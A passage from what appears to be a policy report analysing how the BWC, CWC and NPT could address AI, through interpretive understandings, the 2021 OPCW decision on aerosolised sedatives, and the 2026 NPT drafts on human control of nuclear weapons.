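The sceptics' case is strongest on capability without intent. A company or government that holds a model able to design a pandemic virus breaks no rule in the BWC or CWC if it has no hostile purpose. Borkar and colleagues' definition would not change that, because it still requires a hostile purpose or use in armed conflict. A purpose test can be defended on the grounds that the same model may design vaccines, but the nuclear and chemical regimes also have safeguards and declarations that apply even to states and plants that nobody suspects. The BWC has no comparable binding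 controls even for pathogens, and none of the three treaties has them for AI models.

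## Interpretive statements by treaty members

Treaty members can settle some of these doubts by agreeing on what the text means, without amending it. Such an agreement needs no ratification, so it avoids the years that national parliaments can take to approve an amendment. BWC members have recorded agreements like this since 1980, and CWC members adopted a contested one in 2021. The legal force of these agreements depends on who agreed, how specific the wording is and how far it departs from the treaty text.

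### How an agreed reading acquires legal weight

These statements get their force from Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Besides a treaty's wording, context and purpose, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty, and any later practice in applying it that shows they agree on its meaning. If the practice shows only what some parties think, Article 32 lets an interpreter use it as a supplementary aid.

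The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked on this rule for a decade and adopted 13 conclusions about it in 2018. It calls later agreements "authentic" means of interpretation because they are objective evidence of how the parties understand their treaty. Such an agreement can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. The parties need not intend it to be legally binding, but they must knowingly accept the same interpretation. An agreement carries more weight if it is clear and specific.

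A review conference can produce an agreement in this sense. The Commission concluded that the document can take any form as long as it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. One of its examples comes from the BWC. Article I doesn't specify what biological agents must harm, and in 1991 the members declared that it covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. The declaration didn't specify the kinds of agent, which left room for the later dispute over a crop pest in Cuba.

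These conferences usually decide by consensus, which means only that no government formally objects. A government may keep quiet for the sake of the meeting while rejecting the text, so consensus does not prove agreement in substance. In 2002, the president of a conference on the Convention on Biological Diversity even announced the adoption of guidelines on invasive species while Australia maintained a formal objection. The UN Legal Counsel later advised that a state can join a consensus and still dissociate itself from the substance. The International Law Commission therefore concluded that consensus alone does not establish a later agreement on how to interpret a treaty. How states apply the treaty afterwards may be better evidence of agreement.

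The International Court of Justice had already taken a strict view in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia, supported by New Zealand, argued that Japan could issue such permits only when researchers had no non-lethal method available. Australia cited resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, which includes all members of the convention, as later agreements on what the convention means.

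The Court rejected that argument. Many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so they could not show an agreement between all the parties. Japan had joined the consensus on others, but those only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, not to use them. The Court added that members have a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and so should give its recommendations "due regard". *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* puts more emphasis on how such resolutions can help to interpret a treaty, since they form part of the members' practice when all the members sit in the body that passes them.

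A statement on AI would therefore count as a later agreement only if every member accepted it and it expressed an interpretation of the treaty. A text that merely encouraged governments to monitor AI would not be an interpretation, even if every member supported it.

### The BWC's additional understandings

BWC members call their interpretive statements "additional understandings". The convention's Implementation Support Unit uses the term for text that defines or elaborates the meaning of a provision and for text that gives guidance on carrying it out. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) treats them as one purpose of a review conference.

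A government submits a working paper with the wording it wants. Delegates go through the convention article by article, usually in a committee of the whole, and negotiate a paragraph or two on each. The president or a drafting committee assembles the results into a final declaration, which the conference adopts by consensus. The rules allow a vote as a last resort. Under those for the first conference, which the International Law Commission quotes, members were to make every effort to reach consensus and not to vote on substance until they had exhausted those efforts. In practice, members have relied on consensus.

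The understanding that matters most for AI, that Article I covers new technologies, developed over several conferences. The 1980 conference considered Article I comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. By 1986 genetic engineering had become a practical technology, and members declared that Article I applied to it, as well as to microbiology and biotechnology. In 1996 they added molecular biology and applications of genome research. In 2006 they stopped extending the list and declared instead that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life sciences and in other fields of science. They repeated this declaration in 2011 and 2016.

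Computer science is another field of science, so this formula already covers AI to the extent that AI bears on biological weapons. But it does not settle how Article I applies. Members could all accept the formula and still disagree about whether a model trained to design pathogens is a banned item, part of the banned activity of developing a weapon, or research that the convention does not restrict. The International Law Commission gives more weight to specific agreements, so the general formula would carry little weight in that dispute.

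Another understanding went further beyond the words of Article I, which does not mention using biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, as a United Nations history of the BWC describes, but many governments had joined it while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. In 1996 BWC members agreed that any use of a biological agent without a peaceful justification would in effect violate Article I, because nobody can use a weapon without first making or acquiring it. This avoided the formal amendment Iran had proposed. It is the best precedent for an understanding on AI, because members recognised an unwritten ban by showing that it followed from the treaty's existing bans.

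Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) last agreed on an interpretive statement about Article I in 2016, at the eighth review conference. The fifth conference, which ended in 2002, had produced no such statement, and members did not reaffirm their earlier understandings until 2006. The ninth conference, in 2022, agreed on future work, including the Working Group, but failed to adopt the usual article-by-article review and added no understanding on Article I. In keeping with this, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites no conference later than the eighth when it recalls past understandings of Articles III, V and X.

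An understanding does not expire because a later conference fails to repeat it. According to the International Law Commission, good faith normally prevents a state from simply disowning an interpretation on which others have relied. But the most recent agreed account of what Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers is ten years old and predates the AI systems that now worry biosecurity specialists. Members can next update it at the tenth regular conference, due by 2027, or at a special conference if they call one earlier.

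### The CWC's 2021 decision on aerosolised chemicals

The CWC's members have shown that an interpretive statement can pass without consensus. The CWC allows the use of toxic chemicals such as tear gas for law enforcement, including riot control, if the types and quantities fit that purpose. Some governments had also become interested in chemicals that act on the central nervous system and make people lose consciousness, such as fentanyl and related opioids. Russian security forces sprayed chemicals of this type into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage siege, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement reported by the news site LatestLY (2021). The department also said that some countries were using the law enforcement exemption to conceal offensive weapons work.

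The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had found in a 2018 report that these chemicals do not meet the CWC's definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. Doctors can use them safely under controlled conditions, but as an aerosol they can have a very low safety margin, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the dose has to work fast.

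The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, recommended a text in March 2021. The full conference adopted it on 1 December as the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under its central sentence, aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The conference applied the general purpose criterion to one method of use and concluded that the method could never count as law enforcement. It did not add any chemicals to the schedules or amend the convention.

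The decision does not affect other permitted purposes, such as medicine. The conference acknowledged that its understanding rested on the current state of science, and asked the advisory board to keep reviewing the subject and to report at least to every review conference. It also noted that munitions designed to harm people by releasing these aerosols would be chemical weapons.

Under Article VIII of the CWC, members should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If they cannot agree, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, and abstentions do not count. The proposal had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). In a statement that the OPCW later posted online, Switzerland (2022) regretted the lack of consensus but considered a vote justified after many years of discussion,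 and asked for a roll call.

Members voted 85 to ten in favour of the proposal, which needed 64 of the 95 votes cast. The 85 supporters were only 44% of the OPCW's 193 members, because most of the others abstained or did not take part. The State of Palestine (2021) explained that it abstained on a principle of procedural and substantive integrity and did not object to prohibiting this use of the chemicals.

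Russia was the most prominent opponent. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, argued that the decision ran counter to the CWC and did not specify which chemicals it covered. According to the Russian news agency TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, many used in farming and medicine. His complaint about vagueness has some merit, since the conference attached no list. But a list would have encouraged governments to switch to unlisted chemicals, which the general purpose criterion exists to prevent. Relations were also unusually bad. As SIPRI recounts, Russia was then denying any responsibility for the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, so consensus was unlikely on anything involving its own conduct.

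### What a vote can bind

The vote has its clearest effect inside the OPCW, because the conference directs the organisation's staff and scientific advisers, who now have to treat the understanding as the organisation's position. The vote also constrains the 85 supporters politically, since a government that voted for this reading would struggle to defend its own police if they used such an aerosol.

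The decision has less effect on the ten states that opposed it. Under the reasoning in *Whaling*, a decision that some parties voted against is not a later agreement between the parties. The International Law Commission deals with the OPCW's conference separately from BWC and NPT review conferences because the OPCW's conference is an organ of an international organisation. Such an organisation's practice may contribute to the interpretation of its founding treaty, subject to its own rules. The vote is therefore evidence of what the CWC means, which opponents can try to rebut. Law in Action's blog post *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that they may not feel constrained at all.

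But the opponents are still bound by the CWC. If the majority has read the law enforcement exemption correctly, spraying a sedative into a crowded building was already illegal and would have stayed illegal if the vote had failed. Russia can dispute that reading, but it can no longer present its own as the generally accepted one.

BWC members would gain much less from a vote, because they have no organisation that could apply a majority's interpretation in its daily work, and the outvoted states could cite *Whaling* to argue that there was no agreement. An understanding on AI is therefore worth having under the BWC only if the states most likely to object can accept it.

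### Two illustrative understandings on AI

The following drafts are illustrations written to show what different wording would do. No government has put them forward. The narrow one says as little as possible:

A narrow interpretive statement might read, "The Conference reaffirms that Article I applies to biological agents and toxins designed, modified or produced with the help of artificial intelligence, just as it applies to all others."

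The broad one deals with the models:

> *Illustration (broad version)*
>
> The Conference understands that "develop" in Article I includes training, adapting or using an AI model in order to design, produce or enhance agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification. A model trained or adapted for that purpose is "equipment" within the meaning of Article I.

The narrow version would change almost nothing in law, because Article I and the 2006 formula already cover such agents and toxins. But it would put AI into the agreed record for the first time, so officials could cite it when they ask their own governments for laws or money. A state could also no longer excuse a novel AI-designed organism by saying that the drafters never considered it. The legal status of model weights, training data and advice would remain uncertain.

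The first sentence of the broad version would settle a dispute over when a breach begins. A state that trained a model on pathogen data for its weapons programme would be in breach as soon as it did so, and could no longer claim that it was only doing research until somebody made an agent. The reasoning, that designing a weapon is an ordinary part of developing one, resembles the 1996 understanding on use. Companies that publish general design tools would be unaffected, since they lack the hostile purpose. Governments with biodefence programmes might still worry, because they train models to predict how a virus could evade vaccines. Article I accepts protective purposes as a justification, but a rival could still cite the new sentence when accusing them.

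Much would then depend on how members establish a model's purpose, and drafters could borrow a method from *Whaling*. In that case, the International Court of Justice asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. It looked at evidence such as the sample sizes, the number of whales killed and the scientific output, and did not try to determine what Japanese officials intended. An understanding could likewise list the evidence members should use to judge an AI model's purpose.

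The "equipment" sentence would have the largest effect, because it would make the model a prohibited item. The BWC's ban on transfers would then apply to it, even if the recipient was a militant group. Article II would also require members to destroy such models or convert them to peaceful uses, but nobody has a reliable way to show that every copy of a file is gone.

Neither version would restrict a capable model whose owner has no hostile purpose. CWC members could adopt similar wording by a two-thirds vote, but they need it less because the CWC's bans on preparations and assistance are broader.

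### Proposals so far

Borkar and colleagues proposed a redefinition that would add computer code to the items the BWC bans. It comes closer to the broad version than any other wording scholars have published. Members could hardly present it as an interpretation, because it adds new terms to the definition.

Official drafting has been much more general. In the 2025 draft report, the BWC Working Group's chair proposed that members be "encouraged to maintain continuous vigilance" over "emerging and converging technologies", and that they take national circumstances into account when writing measures against the misuse of biology arising from such technologies. These recommendations do not name AI or interpret Article I. They resemble the whaling resolutions that asked governments to consider non-lethal methods, so adopting them, even unanimously, would not amount to agreement on how the BWC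 applies to an AI model.

Diplomats have discussed the subject in more detail outside the negotiations. *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2026) describes an online briefing for BWC members that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held with the convention's support unit in February 2026. The speakers came from the European Union's AI Office, the University of Cambridge and two AI safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI. They focused on risk-based regulation, early oversight and international cooperation, all of which governments can pursue without first agreeing on what Article I means.

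### Objections to a statement on AI

Some lawyers would worry that a statement on AI implies a gap in the treaty's earlier coverage. If members announce in 2027 that Article I covers AI-assisted development, a state with an older programme might reply that the article did not cover it before. Careful drafting can reduce this risk. The word "reaffirms" signals that the members are describing existing law, and the International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not change it. But the Commission also accepts that an agreed interpretation does not necessarily apply from the day the treaty entered into force, so the worry has some basis.

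Naming AI might also suggest that Article I excludes technologies nobody has named. BWC members named genetic engineering in 1986 and had no difficulty adding genome research ten years later, which makes this less likely. An understanding on AI could repeat the general formula and give AI as an example.

A failed proposal could do more harm than no proposal. If a government proposed the broad version and others blocked it, opponents could later cite that failure as proof that members had never agreed that training a model counts as development. The NPT's members, whose 2026 conference dropped draft language on AI, face a similar risk. Supporters of a BWC statement would therefore be wise to test the wording privately before submitting a working paper, and to have the narrow version ready as a fallback.

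Sceptics also point out that a statement binds weakly. The International Law Commission agrees that even a genuine later agreement is only one of several means of interpretation, and that interpreters must give it appropriate weight but it is not necessarily binding. States can also hedge their acceptance. When members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste agreed in 2011 on how to count the ratifications an amendment needs, Japan put on record that it accepted the method "only in this particular instance". The status of informal agreements is itself unsettled. According to the ICLRC, an international law research centre in Moscow, the Commission is now working on conclusions to help states tell treaties from non-binding agreements.

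This weakness matters less for the BWC than for other treaties because no court regularly hears disputes about the convention. Officials mostly apply it when they write national laws, approve research and decide whether to accuse another government, and an agreed statement can guide them in all these tasks. It cannot stop a government willing to break the convention in secret, but such a government would be no more likely to respect an amendment.

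The most serious legal objection is that a statement may stretch a treaty's text so far that it effectively amends the treaty. States generally accept that they should not use informal agreements to bypass a treaty's amendment procedure, and a parliament may resent being told that the text it approved now means something else. The line between interpretation and amendment is blurred in practice. In 1990 the parties to a convention on dumping waste at sea resolved that it covered the disposal of radioactive waste beneath the seabed when ships delivered the waste. Two legal scholars describe this reading as effectively expanding the definition of "dumping". The parties confirmed it three years later when they amended one of the convention's annexes.

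By that standard, the broad version's sentence on development is probably safe. The convention does not define "develop", a general word whose ordinary meaning includes designing an agent. The sentence on equipment is probably not safe, because it contradicts the limit the drafters set with the words "designed to use". Members who want to ban the models themselves should do so by formal amendment. Putting both sentences into one understanding would let opponents of the equipment sentence use its weakness to discredit the sentence on development.

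## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and AI in nuclear command and control

An agreed statement on AI in nuclear command and control under the NPT would face a difficulty that the BWC and CWC do not present, because the NPT has no rule on command and control for members to interpret. The treaty deals with the spread of nuclear weapons, peaceful uses and disarmament, not with how the five recognised nuclear-weapon states guard, alert or launch the weapons they already have. Members could accuse a non-nuclear-weapon state that used AI to design a warhead of breaching Article II, but they could not cite any article against a nuclear-weapon state that let software judge whether an attack was under way.

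Treaty members have raised the subject anyway. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in 2024, some backed further work by the nuclear-weapon states to keep AI and offensive cyber capabilities from multiplying nuclear risks. The chair recorded this in the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) but cautioned that the paper was not agreed language. At the 2026 review conference in New York, the conference president included a separate paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons in the draft outcome document, then removed it.

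### Whether the NPT is the right forum

The legal argument for raising AI in the NPT starts with Article VI, under which every party must pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and achieve disarmament. If the nuclear-weapon states are competing to speed up warning and launch with AI, a limit on that competition is arguably one of those measures. The preamble also refers to the need to make every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war, and a false alarm that reaches a president through an AI system is such a danger. Under Article VIII, review conferences are meant to check whether members are fulfilling the preamble's purposes as well as the articles. These provisions give a conference good grounds to discuss the matter, but they are much weaker grounds for claiming that any state already has a duty to keep launch decisions in human hands.

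The NPT is also a practical choice because it is the only treaty that commits all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, and its meetings give more than 180 other governments a regular chance to question them. The alternatives are weak. The five have held their own dialogue, the P5 Process, since 2007, but the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes it as underperforming. In April 2026 China's head of disarmament said his country had no interest in the multilateral "strategic stability" talks proposed by the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), a Russian deputy foreign minister later said the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".

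One objection to using the NPT is that a promise made at a review conference would not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, four of the nine states with nuclear weapons, whereas the UN General Assembly includes all nine.

Some non-nuclear states worry instead that rules for running arsenals more safely will become a substitute for getting rid of them. In the 2024 summary, many members insisted that risk reduction complements disarmament and cannot replace it. Mexico argued at the 2026 conference that calls for dialogue among the nuclear-armed states "may even serve to idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". Mexico had brought the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command and control only months before, so it is clearly willing to discuss the subject, but it objects to counting such talks as disarmament.

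The nuclear-weapon states have their own reason to be reluctant to discuss AI in command and control, which is among their most secret activities. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects the topic to meet resistance and even backlash, and finds the discussion so far vague. She suggests that members begin with less political uses of AI, such as helping the IAEA with safeguards. That might get diplomats used to talking about the technology, but agreement on AI for safeguards would not necessarily bring members closer to a rule about launch decisions.

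According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said that talks on AI in nuclear command were under way in Geneva and other forums, and that the NPT review might not deal with military AI directly. Governments can use several forums, but a discussion in Geneva doesn't produce what supporters mainly want from the review conference, a text that all five nuclear-weapon states have accepted as NPT members. Such a text would be valuable because it requires consensus, but that rule also lets any one of the five block it.

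### Promises to keep humans in control

The nuclear-weapon states have already made some non-binding promises. In July 2022, shortly before the previous review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint working paper on responsible practices, in which they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

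China had no part in that paper, but it made a narrower promise two years later. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government published a definition of control or a way to verify the other's compliance. President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, while the NPT conference was in session. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "denuclearization", but he did not claim that anyone had made a commitment.

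Russia is party to neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 statement, so other governments have no joint text to hold it to. Its absence doesn't show that it has automated its launch decisions or intends to.

Mexico's 2025 resolution is only a recommendation, like most General Assembly resolutions, yet four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted against it, all except China. The voting record gives no reasons. The United States, Britain and France are very unlikely to have opposed human control itself, because they had promised it in 2022. They probably either did not want states without nuclear weapons to set terms for systems that they keep secret, or objected to a text about AI's risks because they also see military benefits in the technology. The final NPT drafts kept wording on the "risks and benefits" of new technology, which is consistent with the second explanation, but neither explanation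 is certain. Russia had not promised human control, so it may also have wanted to avoid any commitment at all.

### What "control", "in the loop" and "involvement" leave permitted

Governments use three phrases for the human role in a launch decision but have not agreed on a definition of any of them. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, classifies the result as an incoming missile attack, and ranks three possible responses. An officer passes the top-ranked response to the president, who has a few minutes to decide and approves it.

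Engineers say a process has a "human in the loop" if it stops until a person acts. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The invented case meets this requirement because the missiles would have stayed in their silos without the president's approval. The requirement would prevent a launch that no person has authorised, but the president could still lack enough time, a second source of evidence or a realistic chance of saying no.

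"Human control" can be a more demanding standard. A president who approves a recommendation because they have no other information is arguably not in control of the decision. But the phrase is also vaguer, and a government could claim to satisfy it through decisions made well before any crisis. If a leader ordered missiles to launch automatically when sensors detected nuclear explosions on national territory and headquarters stopped responding, the government could say the launch was under human control because a person chose the conditions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly that situation, although by most accounts it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

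"Human involvement" is the weakest of the three terms on its own, because an officer who only relays the software's recommendation is still involved. It is stronger when paired with "control", as in the 2022 working paper. A leader might exercise control in advance, but involvement suggests that somebody takes part at the time, which makes fully automatic retaliation harder to defend.

The scope of a promise also depends on what humans are supposed to control. Control over nuclear weapons "at all times" would cover their storage, movement and alert status. The US-Chinese statement covers only the "decision to use" them, not early-warning software. The three Western governments went further by including "informing", which covers the intelligence and warnings that reach a leader, but only for actions those governments consider critical. None of these wordings stops a military from using AI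 to sift data or recommend a response, the uses most likely to mislead a leader who still makes the final decision.

### The AI paragraph, draft by draft

The eleventh NPT review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote the outcome document with help from the secretariat and revised it four times as delegations commented. The main changes to the passage on human control and AI were as follows.

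| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Members to seek agreed measures against the risks of emerging technologies, without naming AI |
| Rev. 1, 13 May | Human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons | The same, with the words "in particular artificial intelligence" |
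| Rev. 2, about 17 May | Full and effective human control at all times | Measures to reduce risks, including those of AI |
| Rev. 3, 21 May | None | Discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies |
| Rev. 4, 22 May | None | As in Rev. 3 |

Viet circulated the zero draft only ten days into the conference. Many states supported its call for human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted to strengthen it by requiring the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and several also complained that the draft did not deal adequately with AI in command and control. The Association does not name these states, and it identifies no government that opposed the passage at this stage.

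Viet responded by naming AI in Rev. 1. The full wording of his other changes comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, a user-made comparison of the first two drafts that nobody has officially verified, although it closely matches the passages that the Arms Control Association quotes. If it is accurate, Viet narrowed the call for human control from nuclear weapons at all times, as in the zero draft, to decisions to employ them. He also added a line welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on the subject. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the new phrase, "human control and involvement", in 2022, so he was asking them to repeat in an NPT document something close to what they had already promised.

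The passage on human control survived into Rev. 2, but little of the discussion of that draft is on the public record. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will covered it until some delegations asked for a closed session on Tuesday 19 May. By then, the group's account in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) had reached only paragraph 14. The passage had been paragraph 60 in Rev. 1, so delegations probably held any decisive discussion of it in private.

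Rev. 3, which Viet circulated in the early hours of 21 May, omitted the call for human control. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared it with Rev. 2 the same day and found that a single generic reference to discussing emerging technologies had replaced the whole passage. He thought the change would ease objections from states unwilling to accept binding limits on military AI. But the deleted passage would not have been binding as a treaty is. It called for human control and for members to look for agreed measures, and the nuclear-weapon states could have accepted it without changing any of their systems.

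Viet cut much more than the AI passage. He shortened the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, removed all mention of the expired US-Russian arms treaty New START, and weakened the whole section on reducing nuclear risks. In Rev. 2 he had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert, but in Rev. 3 he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". Viet may have dropped the human-control text because one government rejected it, or because he was removing almost everything specific that the nuclear-weapon states might dislike.

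### Whether Russia alone objected

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, gives the most definite account of who opposed the AI language. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, a report for the news agency IDN, Rauf (2026) writes that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts, and that Viet dropped it from the final version on 22 May. Rauf knows the NPT process well and had sent diplomats in Vienna a paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the last two drafts, but he gives no source for the claim about Russia.

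His dating is also doubtful. Elbahtimy's comparison shows that the human-control text was already missing from Rev. 3, a day before the final version. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares only the first and last drafts, so it can't settle the date, but it confirms that the last draft still contained a general reference to emerging technologies. Rauf adds that Russia blocked AI language in earlier drafts. Russia can't have blocked it completely, since the words were in Rev. 1 and Rev. 2.

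Other reporting from the conference does not single out Russia on this point. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. It attributes two late deletions to apparent Russian objections, but those paragraphs concerned North Korea's weapons programme and the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's reports on the drafts name governments that objected to the passages on nuclear testing, nuclear sharing and no first use, but none that objected to the passage on AI.

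Still, part of Rauf's claim is plausible. The Rev. 1 wording was close to the existing promises of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and China had accepted human control in its statement with Washington. Russia was the only one of the five for which the commitment would have been new. But the three Western governments had voted against the General Assembly's resolution a few months earlier, so they were willing to oppose a UN text on human control even though they supported it in their own statements. Russia probably objected, and it may have objected most strongly, but the available evidence does not establish that it was alone or that Viet removed the passage because of its objection.

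### Why the conference ended without agreement

On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that he would not put Rev. 4 forward for adoption. It was the third consecutive review conference to end without an agreed outcome. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

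The immediate dispute in 2026 was about Iran. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. On the conference's first day, the US delegation objected to Iran serving as one of the vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) adds that the Americans apparently wanted to force a vote, which could have derailed the meeting before it began.

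By the last day, the dispute had come down to paragraph 15 of the draft, which included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage on the attacks against its nuclear facilities. Viet put the paragraph in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on, and spent the day in consultations without finding a compromise.

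Viet said afterwards that "no one blocked consensus", because he had seen that there was none and had not asked for a decision. The US representative, however, said his government had been prepared to accept Rev. 4 and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Both statements can be accurate, since a president who knows that a delegation will object can spare it from objecting in public. Viet acknowledged difficulties with more than one section of the text, but called the language on Iran a very important reason for the failure.

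Some observers see the quarrel over one paragraph as a symptom of deeper problems. Sethi and Samudra (2026) blame the members collectively and trace their divisions to structural problems in the treaty that have been growing for decades. They argue that members could gloss over their differences in the past when the five nuclear-weapon states took a common position and brought their allies with them. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more of the blame on those five states. He argues that none of them can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations under Article VI, and that they forced out passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. These explanations account for how little was left in the document by 22 May, but not for the members' failure to adopt even that. The dispute between Iran and the United States is enough to explain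 that failure.

AI does not appear to have contributed to the failure. The passage that might have caused trouble had been removed before the final day, and none of these accounts lists AI among the unresolved disputes. Russia, which Rauf accuses of opposing the AI language, said it deeply regretted that Viet had not put the draft forward for adoption. The United States also said it could have accepted the text, which suggests that neither government still seriously objected to the remaining reference to emerging technologies.

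Even if members had agreed on Iran and adopted Rev. 4, they would not have committed to human control. The draft's most specific provision on AI was to discuss the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, as one of several voluntary ways to reduce danger. Supporters of human-control language had lost the argument over including it during drafting, at least a day before the conference failed.

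Removing the appeal for human control from Viet's drafts has little legal effect. No article of the NPT required human control before the conference, and the drafts appealed to governments without interpreting the treaty, so the removal did not reject a reading of the law. The promises of 2022 and 2024 also still stand. The political harm is greater because opponents can now cite the deletion, as they could with any failed proposal.

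Members will next hold a preparatory meeting in 2028 and a review conference in 2031. Governments that want to try again could start from Rev. 1, whose wording is closest to what three of the five nuclear-weapon states have already said in public. Before drafting begins, they could also ask Russia whether it will make the same promise on its own. If Russia agreed, the text would be much easier to negotiate, and if it refused, they would know where the objection lay.

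## Scientific advice on AI inside the treaties

Some disputes about AI among treaty members are about facts, such as how much skill a chemist still needs when software plans the work. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a standing procedure for putting such questions to scientists, which led to a 120-page report on AI in March 2026. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no such procedure, but they have provisionally agreed on much of the text that would create one.

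### From a technical finding to a treaty decision

The OPCW's Director-General takes advice from a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. Before each review conference, the Director-General asks the board to report on developments in science and then writes a response for the member states, such as *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). For a narrower subject, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group that includes outside specialists. The group reports to the board, which decides whether to adopt its findings, and the Director-General then decides whether to endorse them.

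Endorsement does not bind any government. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, can carry out recommendations that fit its existing powers and budget. Recommendations that need more money or put new duties on member states require those states' approval, which can take years. The 2021 understanding on sedative aerosols, for example, came three years after the board's report on them.

The OPCW took up AI gradually. Its Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI in part of a chapter in 2018, and in 2023 advised the organisation to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely. In April 2024 the Director-General consulted ten outside experts, and in July he announced a temporary working group on AI.

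Before the group began work, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI and the convention in Rabat in October 2024. It drew 190 participants from governments, industry, universities and other organisations, representing 46 member states. The OPCW (2025) later highlighted two of the conference's messages, that every region should have access to AI's benefits and that AI should help developing countries carry out the convention.

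### The OPCW's working group on AI

The working group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its terms of reference covered six technical areas, including chemical synthesis planning, automated production, data reliability and inspector training. The group also had to examine which warning signs might reveal misuse of AI, which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use, and which existing AI safeguards could help prevent misuse.

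The working group's 15 members came from 14 states. Three were members of the advisory board and 12 were outsiders, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif, a Moroccan professor, was her deputy. Most of the others were academics, but one worked for Google DeepMind, one worked for Chemical.AI, which makes synthesis-planning software, and one was a colonel in the Austrian army. The European Union and the United States paid for the work.

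The full group met three times, in April, June and September 2025. China hosted the June meeting in Shanghai, at an AI centre for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Members also held video calls every two weeks from March to November. They heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and agreed on the findings and recommendations by consensus. They used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine their contributions into draft text, which they then reviewed.

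### Findings on synthesis, laboratories and signs of misuse

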